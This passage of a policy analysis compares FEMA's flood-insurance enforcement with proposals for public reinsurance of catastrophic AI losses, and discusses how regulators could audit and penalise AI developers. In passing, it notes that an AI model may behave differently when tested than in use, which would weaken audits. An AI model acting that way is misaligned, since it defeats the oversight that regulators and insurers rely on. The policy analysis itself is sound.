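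But FEMA took 18 months after the hurricane to announce a penalty and another year to remove the one discount it did take away. By then many owners had finished rebuilding. FEMA also judged the county mainly on documents and cleared it while known violations remained unresolved. The case suggests that a large enough financial threat can make local governments find permits, open enforcement cases and write better procedures, but it is still unknown whether such a threat gets houses raised.

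Other communities may not have felt threatened. A floodplain consultant to Lee County and Bonita Springs told the Miami Herald that improper rebuilding after storms is a statewide problem and that an audit of any community after a hurricane like Ian would find mistakes. If so, local officials elsewhere in Florida might conclude that the five governments were unlucky that FEMA examined them so closely.

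The most useful missing numbers concern the 6,240 homes in unincorporated Lee County that FEMA thought might be substantially damaged. The county could report how many it assessed, how many it found to be over the 50% threshold, and how many of those their owners raised or demolished, with dates. A jump in corrections after March 2024 would suggest that the threat worked, while a steady pace since 2022 would suggest that the county was already working through a backlog.

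FEMA could use its own audit records to test nationally whether the threat of penalties works. For each serious violation, it would need the date an auditor found it, the date FEMA first threatened a penalty, and the date someone corrected the building itself. It could then check whether corrections speed up after a threat, and whether communities with large discounts at stake act faster than those that face only the $50 surcharge. That comparison would have to account for size and wealth, because communities with discounts tend to have more staff to fix problems.

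## Proposals for public AI reinsurance and the safety conditions they attach

Some writers propose public reinsurance for disasters caused by AI systems. The federal government would pay only the part of a loss too large for private insurers and AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to cover. The proposals give more detail on who would pay than on who would check that developers had met the safety conditions for coverage.

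### Why private insurance may fall short

AI developers cannot buy much insurance. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. A disaster could cost far more. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) uses Hurricane Katrina, at about $125 billion, as a comparison. If the damages exceeded what a developer owns, it would be what lawyers call "judgment-proof", and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

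One AI failure could also affect many policies at once, as a flood does in a river town. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. An insurer may therefore cover thousands of unrelated businesses that all run on the same faulty model.

Insurers also have little history for setting prices. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people overstate this problem, because nuclear insurers in the 1970s also had very little data, yet their estimate of the rate of serious incidents proved roughly right. They expected one per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000. But AI models change within months, whereas a reactor design stays the same for decades.

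*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes improving estimates of AI losses by copying an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance program. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. Doing the same for AI would be cheap, since the paper notes that the whole terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. The exercise would show how large a loss might be but not how likely it is, and an insurer needs both to set a premium.

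Supporters of public cover also argue that the government already carries the risk. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that no government can credibly promise to refuse help after a major disaster. If taxpayers will pay anyway, it is better to collect money from developers beforehand.

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that the problem is so serious. They argued in May 2026 that a market for AI insurance would develop as the market for cyber insurance did. A few specialist insurers now sell AI policies, but the limits reach only about $50 million per customer. That may be enough for a business whose chatbot gives bad advice, but these policies are little evidence of whether anyone will insure a catastrophe.

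### Would public cover encourage risk-taking?

The main objection to public coverage is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. A safety measure costing $100 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent an average of $250 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying. The table shows how much of that benefit the developer would receive.

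| Who pays for the disaster | Developer's average yearly saving from the safety measure |
|---|---|
| The developer, until its $50 billion runs out | $25 million |
| The developer pays the first $10 billion and the government pays the rest, free of charge | $5 million |
| The same, but the developer pays a yearly fee equal to the government's expected cost | $250 million |

Free public cover further weakens the developer's incentive to reduce risk, but the developer would not buy the safety measure even in the first case. Friedman similarly argues that developers already escape the cost of any damage they cannot pay for. Only the fee makes the measure worth $100 million to the developer, and the fee works only if the government can tell that the risk has fallen. If it can't, the government could make the measure a condition of cover, but someone would then have to check that the developer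 has adopted it.

Existing federal programs have not solved this pricing problem. Trout and Koyejo's group call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking. In the nuclear program, the government set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout observes that an operator could lower that fee only by building a smaller plant, not by running it more carefully.

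### Plans that divide losses into layers

Most proposals for public AI reinsurance borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made nuclear power insurable. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident. All the reactor operators together cover about the next $13 billion, so each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. The government backs both layers of coverage.

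*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposed a three-tier insurance system for AI. Developers would have to carry private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance would cover rare, extreme losses. Stetler's pool therefore differs from the nuclear industry's, which exists for the worst accidents.

The paper's abstract lists "flood reinsurance" with nuclear power, terrorism, crop insurance and medical malpractice as precedents showing that the government can stabilize private insurance without heavy regulation. It does not mention that federal flood insurance requires communities to enforce building standards, or that it offers discounts in communities that exceed them. The abstract of the later version, in the *Southern Illinois University Law Journal*, names nuclear energy, agriculture, healthcare and finance,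 but not floods.

"Flood reinsurance" is also an odd description of the NFIP as it works today, although it would have suited the original 1968 design.

One idea in Stetler's abstract resembles the NFIP's bargain. The proposed system would use "adaptive eligibility criteria", which suggests that developers would have to meet safety requirements to get cover and that the requirements would change with the technology. The criteria matter more for safety than any other part of the plan, but the abstract does not describe them.

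Renee Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025) also takes the nuclear program as a model. It sets out a pricing model and the oversight that government-backed cover would need.

Allen's CSIS paper also proposes a layer of federal money above private insurance and an industry pool, but it would introduce the system in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and identify which losses businesses cannot insure. Meanwhile, Congress would prepare the federal layer, then set its size once the data were available. Allen argues that if the private market can cope, the federal layer would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But even if it never paid out, developers could take more risk because they expect a rescue.

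Allen cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues for the size of the layers, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But Trout and colleagues give $500 million as the first layer of the nuclear program and describe the proportions in their AI diagram as illustrative, so the numbers are closer to a nuclear precedent than to an estimate of what AI needs.

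Allen recognizes that AI fits the nuclear model poorly. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, so accidents are easy to identify. A faulty AI model might cause small losses at thousands of otherwise unrelated companies. Allen therefore wants Congress to define in advance which kinds of failure count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. Unclear terms can lead to long disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers, for example, fought over whether a 2017 cyberattack was an act of war, with $1.4 billion at stake, and did not settle until January 2024.

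Whether safety conditions apply to developers also depends on whose losses the government reinsures. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. Much of the damage from a faulty model could therefore fall on the customers and their insurers. If the government reinsured those insurers, the developer might not have to pay for the cover or meet any conditions to keep it. Allen says an AI version would need a new way to divide the first losses among developers and the businesses that use their models, but does not propose one.

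### A fee for every training run

Under Trout's 2024 plan, the government would promise to cover developers' disaster losses directly, without private insurers, which makes the plan an indemnity rather than reinsurance. Anyone who trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run.

A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do. To estimate how likely they are, it would survey experts every year, including AI developers. It might ask, for example, how likely a given disaster is within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Developers have an incentive to understate the risk.

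The plan addresses this with a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers the question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If experts expect 10% of the group to say "one in a thousand" and 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. The agency could also ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee.

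The fees could fund safety research through a matching formula that favors projects that several competing developers find useful enough to back. Under the standard version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. The government adds nothing if a single developer gives the whole $4 million.

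The weak point is the fee, which Trout recommends basing on computing power. If the survey's questions distinguish models only by size, a careful developer and a careless one will pay the same for equally large models. Trout finds a similar fault in the nuclear fees. The plan mentions individual fees but doesn't explain how experts would learn enough about each developer's safety work to set them.

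In the 2026 article, Trout argues that even premiums based only on size discourage excessive activity, because a company that does more of something risky pays more. But these premiums give a developer a reason to train fewer large models, not to make each one safer.

### Alternatives without a public reinsurer

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose using investors' money instead of taxpayers', through catastrophe bonds like those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets and release it to pay for damage if a specified AI disaster occurred. In return, the developer would pay the investors a high yearly rate.

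Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want a return of 10% to 14% a year, enough to cover the 2% loss plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Even $500 million is only 0.4% of the damage from Katrina, although they think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

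Each developer's payment would also depend on a safety index, so a safer company would pay less. The saving would be small at this scale. If a better score cut the rate on $100 million of bonds from 14% to 10%, the developer would save $4 million a year. Reti and Weil say the leading companies already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance. Trout and Koyejo's group add that someone still has to assess the risk before investors can price it, so bonds do not remove the need for standards and audits.

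Friedman would make developers insure one another. If one caused a disaster it could not fully pay for, the others would have to cover the rest, each in proportion to its risk. Suppose the damage is $80 billion and the responsible developer can pay $50 billion. A competitor that accounts for 40% of the other companies' combined risk would owe $12 billion of the remaining $30 billion.

The prospect of such a bill would give developers a strong reason to monitor each other, and they understand the technology better than most regulators. But Friedman would estimate a company's risk from its computing power, model size and revenue, which reflect how big the company is more than how careful it is. The article also does not specify who would pay if the damage exceeded what the whole industry could afford, which is the case public reinsurance is meant to cover.

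A related idea is a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own. Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani argued for one in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). All three have worked for a company that sells AI insurance. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research, with developers' own money at stake. The nuclear industry has had such a mutual for decades, so the idea is less speculative than most of the other proposals. A mutual could also provide the industry layer of coverage beneath a federal layer.

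### Who would check the developers?

The proposals give very different answers on how anyone would know whether a developer was operating safely.

| Proposal | Who judges safety | How often | What follows a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's indemnity | Experts, through a survey; no inspections | Yearly | Higher fees |
| CSIS | Licensed private verifiers | Every six months for large developers, under a House draft | Fines under that draft; no stated effect on federal cover |
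| Catastrophe bonds | Outside auditors, whose findings feed the safety index | Not stated | Higher payments to investors |
| Shared liability | Other developers, perhaps with outside audits | Not stated | A larger share of other companies' disasters, if the formula detects the problem |

The CSIS paper has the most developed system of checks. It supports independent verification organizations, private bodies that a government licenses to test AI systems against safety standards. The nonprofit Fathom developed the idea and sponsored the paper.

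The House draft in the table is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would apply to companies that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each company would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted documents. A federal office could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model. The penalty for each violation would be up to $1 million per day.

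These fines do not depend on insurance. Allen recommends the federal backstop and the verifiers separately, and says governments could adopt either without the other. Allen never says that a developer who failed verification would lose federal cover or pay more for it. Linking cover to verification would be a simple change, but it would raise the hard question of whether the government should withdraw cover from a company whose failure would hurt thousands of others. Allen does not discuss this question.

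The verifiers may also be too close to the companies they check. Weil objects in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that nobody in such a system loses money if a verifier is too lenient. An insurer would lose money by being too lenient, so Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules address the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a verifier could still be lenient with a developer to keep it as a client.

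The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a private insurer that employs several of the people who wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, already ties cover to checks of this kind. It insures AI products only if they meet its safety standard, and has outside evaluators test them every three months. It covers up to $50 million per customer, so its experience may be weak evidence of whether an insurer would refuse to cover a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

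Trout and colleagues give the clearest account of what the government could ask for in return for public cover. They say that if it committed in advance to pay for extreme losses, it could demand security measures, transparency and contributions from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could produce. They call their discussion preliminary, and it does not cover who would inspect developers, how often, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

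Friedman says more about what should happen after a disaster. A developer would normally have to exhaust its own funds before the others paid anything. If the law let the others pay earlier, perhaps to keep a useful company alive, their payments could be loans. The government could also deny the developer grants and legal protections. These penalties all come after the harm, whereas a condition on cover could apply while there was still time to prevent it.

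### What governments have done so far

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted public reinsurance for AI developers' extreme losses. There also appears to be no bill in Congress to create it, unless a broader AI bill includes such a clause.

China has come closest to public reinsurance for AI. In March 2026, four government agencies issued guidelines that call for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for priority technologies, including AI, with pilots in three regions. The CSIS paper describes the purpose as speeding up the use of these technologies and mentions no safety conditions for developers.

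The closest US program to public AI reinsurance is the federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which expires at the end of 2027. A House bill, H.R. 7128, would renew it for seven years, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society, and senators from both parties introduced their own bill to extend it in April 2026. The program can cover a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism. Insurance claims might therefore qualify if terrorists used an AI model to shut down a power grid, but they would not if the model did the same damage by accident.

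The Trump administration has emphasized lawsuits more than insurance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that existing liability law would do more than new rules to make AI safer, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and few precedents show who must pay when an AI system causes harm on its own. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the president's AI task force recommended easing liability in November to encourage companies to disclose problems.

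Any reinsurance plan will achieve less if courts rarely hold AI developers liable. Liability insurance pays only what a developer legally owes, so developers who are unlikely to be held liable will have little reason to buy cover or to accept safety conditions to keep it.

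## Which lessons from flood insurance carry over to AI developers

The proposals for public AI reinsurance do not settle how a government would hold developers to safety conditions. The federal government has tried to hold towns to building rules through its flood insurance program since 1968, but the lessons apply only where developers resemble towns. Developers would be easier to supervise in some ways, but an AI program would lack some of the flood program's advantages.

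GAO's flood reports do not cover AI, so applying their findings to AI developers is an inference. Writers on AI governance have made some of the same recommendations for other reasons.

### A handful of developers instead of 22,000 towns

In 2019, FEMA and the states had roughly one specialist for every 90 communities, according to GAO. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to oversee. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that regulates developers of advanced AI models. Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that having few developers makes enforcement cheaper and reviews quicker and more thorough, but adds that the number may not stay small.

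FEMA's 2026 grants to states for floodplain oversight total $15 million, or about $660 per community. Divided among ten AI developers, the same amount would be $1.5 million each. Auditing an AI company costs far more than checking on a town by phone, but the leading developers reportedly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on safety and compliance, so they could afford a yearly audit.

Sanctions would be harder to impose on AI developers, however, because there are so few leading ones. FEMA put Moffett, Oklahoma, which had nine policies, on probation but spared unincorporated Lee County, which had 51,103. Lee County's size may not be the reason, since it had corrected many of its problems. But every leading AI developer would be large in the same way, because so many businesses rely on the same few models that excluding one developer could disrupt thousands of customers.

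Developers would also need the regulator more often than towns need FEMA. A town with flood insurance can keep it for years without asking FEMA for anything. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that companies have strong reasons to behave well when they will need a regulator's approval again, as drug companies do. Newer AI models overtake the best ones every year, so a developer that needed cover for each new model would soon have to return to the regulator.

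The same paper calls it a "deep challenge" to catch a developer that secretly runs an unapproved model, although large training runs are easier to detect. FEMA's auditors have less trouble finding new houses, which are visible from the street.

### Who suffers from the penalty

When FEMA puts a community on probation for neglecting floodplain rules, homeowners with flood policies there pay a $50 surcharge however careful they have been, while the officials responsible mostly escape it. A fine on an AI developer would fall on the company that decided not to comply, so a regulator would lack one of FEMA's best reasons for leniency.

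The advantage disappears if the penalty is loss of cover. The developer in the earlier example is worth $50 billion and causes a $500 billion disaster. If the government had canceled the developer's cover a month before, the victims could collect at most a tenth of their losses, though they had no say in how the developer managed its models. They would be like the careful homeowners in a suspended town. The government would probably come under heavy pressure to pay them anyway, and the developer might count on that.

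Large fines could also make a struggling company less safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric's model of companies that could fail from either poor profits or the cost of an accident. In the model, when poor profits are the greater threat, a company takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take. A developer in that position might respond to a heavy fine by cutting its safety staff. The flood program offers little guidance here, because towns rarely go out of business.

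### Almost no losses to learn from

Researchers have decades of flood claims data and still disagree about how much the Community Rating System reduces losses. The evidence for individual measures can be clearer. GAO cites a FEMA study of 23 homes in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, whose owners raised them after a hurricane in 2005. When another hurricane struck in 2012, the homes suffered significantly less damage.

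Nobody can run a similar check on measures against extreme AI losses. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, and a safety measure halves that chance. Over 20 years, the chance of no disaster is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, without the measure and 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, with it. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the measure worked, and by then the developers would be building very different models.

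A regulator would have to rely on substitutes for loss data. Trout points out that stress-testing a live AI system is fairly cheap, which nobody could do with a nuclear plant. Carpenter and colleagues propose copying another substitute, the yearly loss estimate, from the terrorism program. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in that program's estimate since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

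Neither substitute shows how often disasters will happen. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. An AI rating would therefore probably start out less reliable than the flood discounts, which GAO considers poorly matched to risk.

### Standards that go out of date

A floor that a surveyor measures at 13 feet will normally still be at 13 feet a year later. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate conclusion from an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between yearly audits.

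Experts also disagree about what developers should have to do. Illinois avoids settling the question by having auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). This is like letting a town choose its own base flood elevation. Companies would have a reason to promise less, because a developer with ambitious commitments might fail an audit that one with weak commitments could easily pass.

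Fixed federal standards can become outdated. FEMA's minimum building standards are about 50 years old, and an AI rule might be obsolete after two years. Connecticut is trying a less rigid approach. Under a law signed in June 2026, the state will set the safety outcomes and license up to five private organizations to write the technical criteria and check companies against them, according to Allen's CSIS paper. The pilot is voluntary, so it will not show whether the arrangement works on developers that would rather avoid it.

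### What would make developers need the cover

Communities joined the NFIP in large numbers only after Congress tied mortgages and federal aid to membership in 1973. AI developers might be as slow to join public reinsurance. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains, a company that could not pay for all the damage from a disaster has no reason to insure against the portion it would never have to pay. Trout adds that the largest developers would probably insure themselves through subsidiaries called captives, as Google and Microsoft already do.

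The simplest way to get AI developers to buy insurance is to require it by law, as both Stetler and Trout propose. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that a requirement also keeps premiums down, because insurers are not left with only the riskiest customers. Researchers have found some evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes for pollution and other environmental damage.

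Governments could instead make cover a condition of something developers want. Brundage and colleagues recommend that government contracts require AI companies to have explicit cover for AI risks. Allen gives an example from shipping, where nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance. Iran's exports therefore fell sharply when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012.

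The closest equivalent to the 1973 mortgage rule might be to stop banks from financing a data center unless the developer using it is insured. This is an inference from the flood program. A developer with enough cash to build without a loan would escape the requirement, just as a homeowner without a mortgage does.

Making cover essential also makes withdrawing it more drastic. The 1973 law greatly increased the harm suspension does to a town, and FEMA has rarely suspended one for poor enforcement. If a developer could not legally operate without cover, canceling it would shut the developer down. A regulator might be even more reluctant to do that than FEMA is to suspend a town.

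### When does compliance pay?

A developer that cares only about money will comply with a safety condition if

cost of complying < chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × size of the sanction

with the cost and both chances measured over a year.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar formula to companies that handle personal data in India. In its illustrative example, complying costs 100 million rupees a year, while a company that is caught loses 3.5 billion rupees in fines and reputational damage. Complying therefore pays if there is more than about a 3% chance that a data breach will occur, be detected and lead to a sanction. The paper concludes that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

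Detection and sanctions are worth separating because FEMA often knew about violations for years without penalizing anyone. The table applies the formula to an AI developer, and all its figures are invented. Complying costs $100 million a year, and the sanction is $1 billion. An audit catches a violation half the time, so the yearly chance of detection is 10% with one audit every five years and 50% with yearly audits. A regulator with discretion penalizes 10% of the violations it finds. Automatic sanctions apply to 90% of detected violations, since some developers will appeal successfully.

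| Audits | Sanctions | Expected yearly penalty | Does complying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five years | Discretionary | 0.10 × 0.10 × $1 billion = $10 million | No |
| Yearly | Discretionary | 0.50 × 0.10 × $1 billion = $50 million | No |
| Every five years | Automatic | 0.10 × 0.90 × $1 billion = $90 million | No |
| Yearly | Automatic | 0.50 × 0.90 × $1 billion = $450 million | Yes |

With these figures, neither change is enough alone, but if complying cost $80 million, automatic sanctions would be enough even with rare audits.

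A government could try to make up for rare audits with a larger penalty. In the first row, the sanction would have to exceed $10 billion for complying to save the developer money, compared with about $222 million in the last row. But regulators hesitate to impose very large penalties, just as FEMA hesitates to use suspension. If making a sanction ten times larger makes the regulator one-tenth as likely to impose it, the developer's expected penalty stays the same.

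Under the House draft described earlier, a violation that lasted a year could cost a developer $365 million in fines. With yearly audits and automatic sanctions, the expected penalty would be $164 million, enough to make complying cheaper than violating in this example. With rare audits and discretionary sanctions, the expected penalty would be less than $4 million.

The formula leaves out reasons to comply that don't come from the regulator. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a safer AI model lowers safety costs for the businesses that build on it, so its developer can charge them more. But the paper's analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement, which would make any fine over $100 million sufficient in the example above. That assumption is optimistic, given that Kirkland, Illinois, ignored warnings for 20 years before FEMA put it on probation.

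The formula also assumes that violators know they are breaking the rules. Some towns miss violations because their inspectors are overwhelmed, and a developer may believe that an unsafe model is safe. In those cases, the audit may do more good than the penalty.

### Fixed audit dates and protected funds

FEMA missed its audit goal for most high-risk communities in Florida and Texas, partly because disasters drew staff away. It also halted the rating system's checks by canceling a single contract. An AI program could reduce both risks by setting the audit interval in law and paying for audits from a fund reserved for that purpose. Developers' fees could supply the money.

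The need for a protected fund is inferred from FEMA's troubles, but lawmakers have already taken up the idea of fixed audit intervals. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The House draft also sets a fixed interval and would give $100 million a year to the federal office that licenses the verifiers.

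A developer that knows the audit date can prepare for it, and may relax afterward. Brundage and colleagues want extra reviews after serious incidents and major changes to a model, and automated monitoring between reviews. A developer might then split a major change into small updates to avoid a review, much as a homeowner can split repairs between two permits to stay under the 50% threshold. Several Florida communities have closed the permit loophole by adding up an owner's improvements over time. An AI regulator could add up all the changes to a model since its last audit.

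### Published findings and firm deadlines

Some local officials had never heard about suspect buildings in their towns that FEMA had on file. For each problem, an AI regulator could publish how serious it is, the date an auditor found it and the date the developer fixed it. Outsiders could then see whether serious problems were going uncorrected for years, as happened in the flood program.

Publishing full audit reports could help attackers by revealing weak safeguards. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted public reports, with complete versions for company boards and sometimes regulators. Publicity might also make employees less willing to admit mistakes. Allen notes that American pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses a year to a confidential system that removes their names and gives them some protection from penalties. It may be best to publish auditors'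 findings but keep employees' voluntary reports confidential.

Another lesson from the flood program is to set deadlines for correcting problems. FEMA gives towns a firm deadline for adopting new standards, but in 2020 it had none for fixing poor enforcement. It later told GAO that its new record system would address this gap.

The effect of an automatic deadline still depends on who decides whether a town or developer has met it. FEMA (2024) wrote to Lee County in July that its regulations "require us to place Lee County on probation" if the county missed the November deadline. FEMA (2024) then did not put the county on probation, although some enforcement cases were still open. A deadline for an AI developer would need a test that leaves less room for negotiation, such as whether an independent auditor can still reproduce the failure.

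Deadlines work best when people know how to fix the problem. A contractor can raise a house within months, but researchers cannot always promise to remove a dangerous behavior from a model by a certain date. The regulator would therefore have to let a developer comply by restricting or withdrawing the model. Doing so could cost the developer of a popular model billions of dollars, so it would fight hard for an extension.

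### Penalties that keep victims covered

Most communities face no penalty between FEMA's $50 surcharge and suspension, although the threat to Lee County's discount suggests that an intermediate penalty can work. The table shows an invented series of steps for an AI developer, based on the gap in FEMA's penalties.

| Time after a missed deadline | Penalty for the developer | Cover for victims |
|---|---|---|
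| 1 day | Yearly fee rises by half | Unchanged |
| 3 months | Yearly fee doubles | Unchanged |
| 6 months | No cover for new models | Existing models stay covered |
| 12 months | Developer must repay whatever the government pays out | Government still pays victims |

If cover is compulsory, the six-month step stops the developer from releasing anything new. That would be a serious penalty because competitors soon overtake any model, but it would not cut off existing customers.

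Guaranteeing payment to victims removes some of the pressure on the developer. The repayment rule restores little of it in the largest disasters, because a company worth $50 billion cannot repay $500 billion. Most of the pressure would have to come from the earlier steps, which apply while the developer can still pay.

The law should also set a fixed length for each penalty. FEMA restored Fort Myers Beach's discount long before the end of the two-year wait it had announced. A fixed term would be unfair to a developer that corrected everything quickly, but without one, developers might expect their penalties to end early too.

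### Discounts only for what reduces losses

Trout and colleagues recommend a rating schedule for AI agents, modeled on the one ISO uses to grade towns' fire protection. FEMA's flood ratings also resemble ISO's system, but according to GAO, most of the activities they reward do not protect buildings already insured. An AI schedule could repeat this mistake by giving points for policies, training courses and committees that do little to prevent a disaster.

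The strict version of this lesson may be unworkable. Hardly any safety measure has a record of preventing extreme AI losses, because there have been almost no such losses. A regulator that required such a record might give no discounts, or reward only measures that are easy to test. It might also give no credit to a developer for deciding not to build a dangerous model, which is the AI equivalent of leaving a floodplain undeveloped.

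As a compromise, the program could give small, temporary discounts for measures that perform well in tests and require other valuable measures as a condition of cover. For example, if a developer's fee is $100 million a year, a promising new safeguard might earn 2% off for two years. If later tests showed that the safeguard did not work, the program would have lost $4 million.

### Ratings that expire

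FEMA left towns' discounts in place after the rating checks stopped in 2026, although some towns may no longer qualify. An AI developer's discount could instead end automatically unless an auditor renewed it within, say, a year. Brundage and colleagues go further and argue that audit findings should lapse as soon as their key assumptions no longer hold.

Letting discounts expire can punish a developer for the regulator's failure. If flood discounts had ended when FEMA canceled ISO's contract, residents of about 1,500 communities could have faced higher premiums. A fairer rule might let a developer hire another licensed auditor when the regulator misses an audit deadline, or reduce the discount gradually. Expiry would also give developers a reason to defend the audit budget. Lake County, Florida, did so when its upgrade stalled, while towns whose discounts continued without review had less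 reason to complain.

Trout proposes that the whole indemnity program either expire or shift more of the risk to developers over time, so that it does not outlive its usefulness. The NFIP's repeated short-term extensions and lapses show the danger of a simple end date. Anyone harmed by an AI disaster during a similar lapse might have no coverage. Federal nuclear indemnity is a better precedent because the government phased it out as the industry took on more of the risk.
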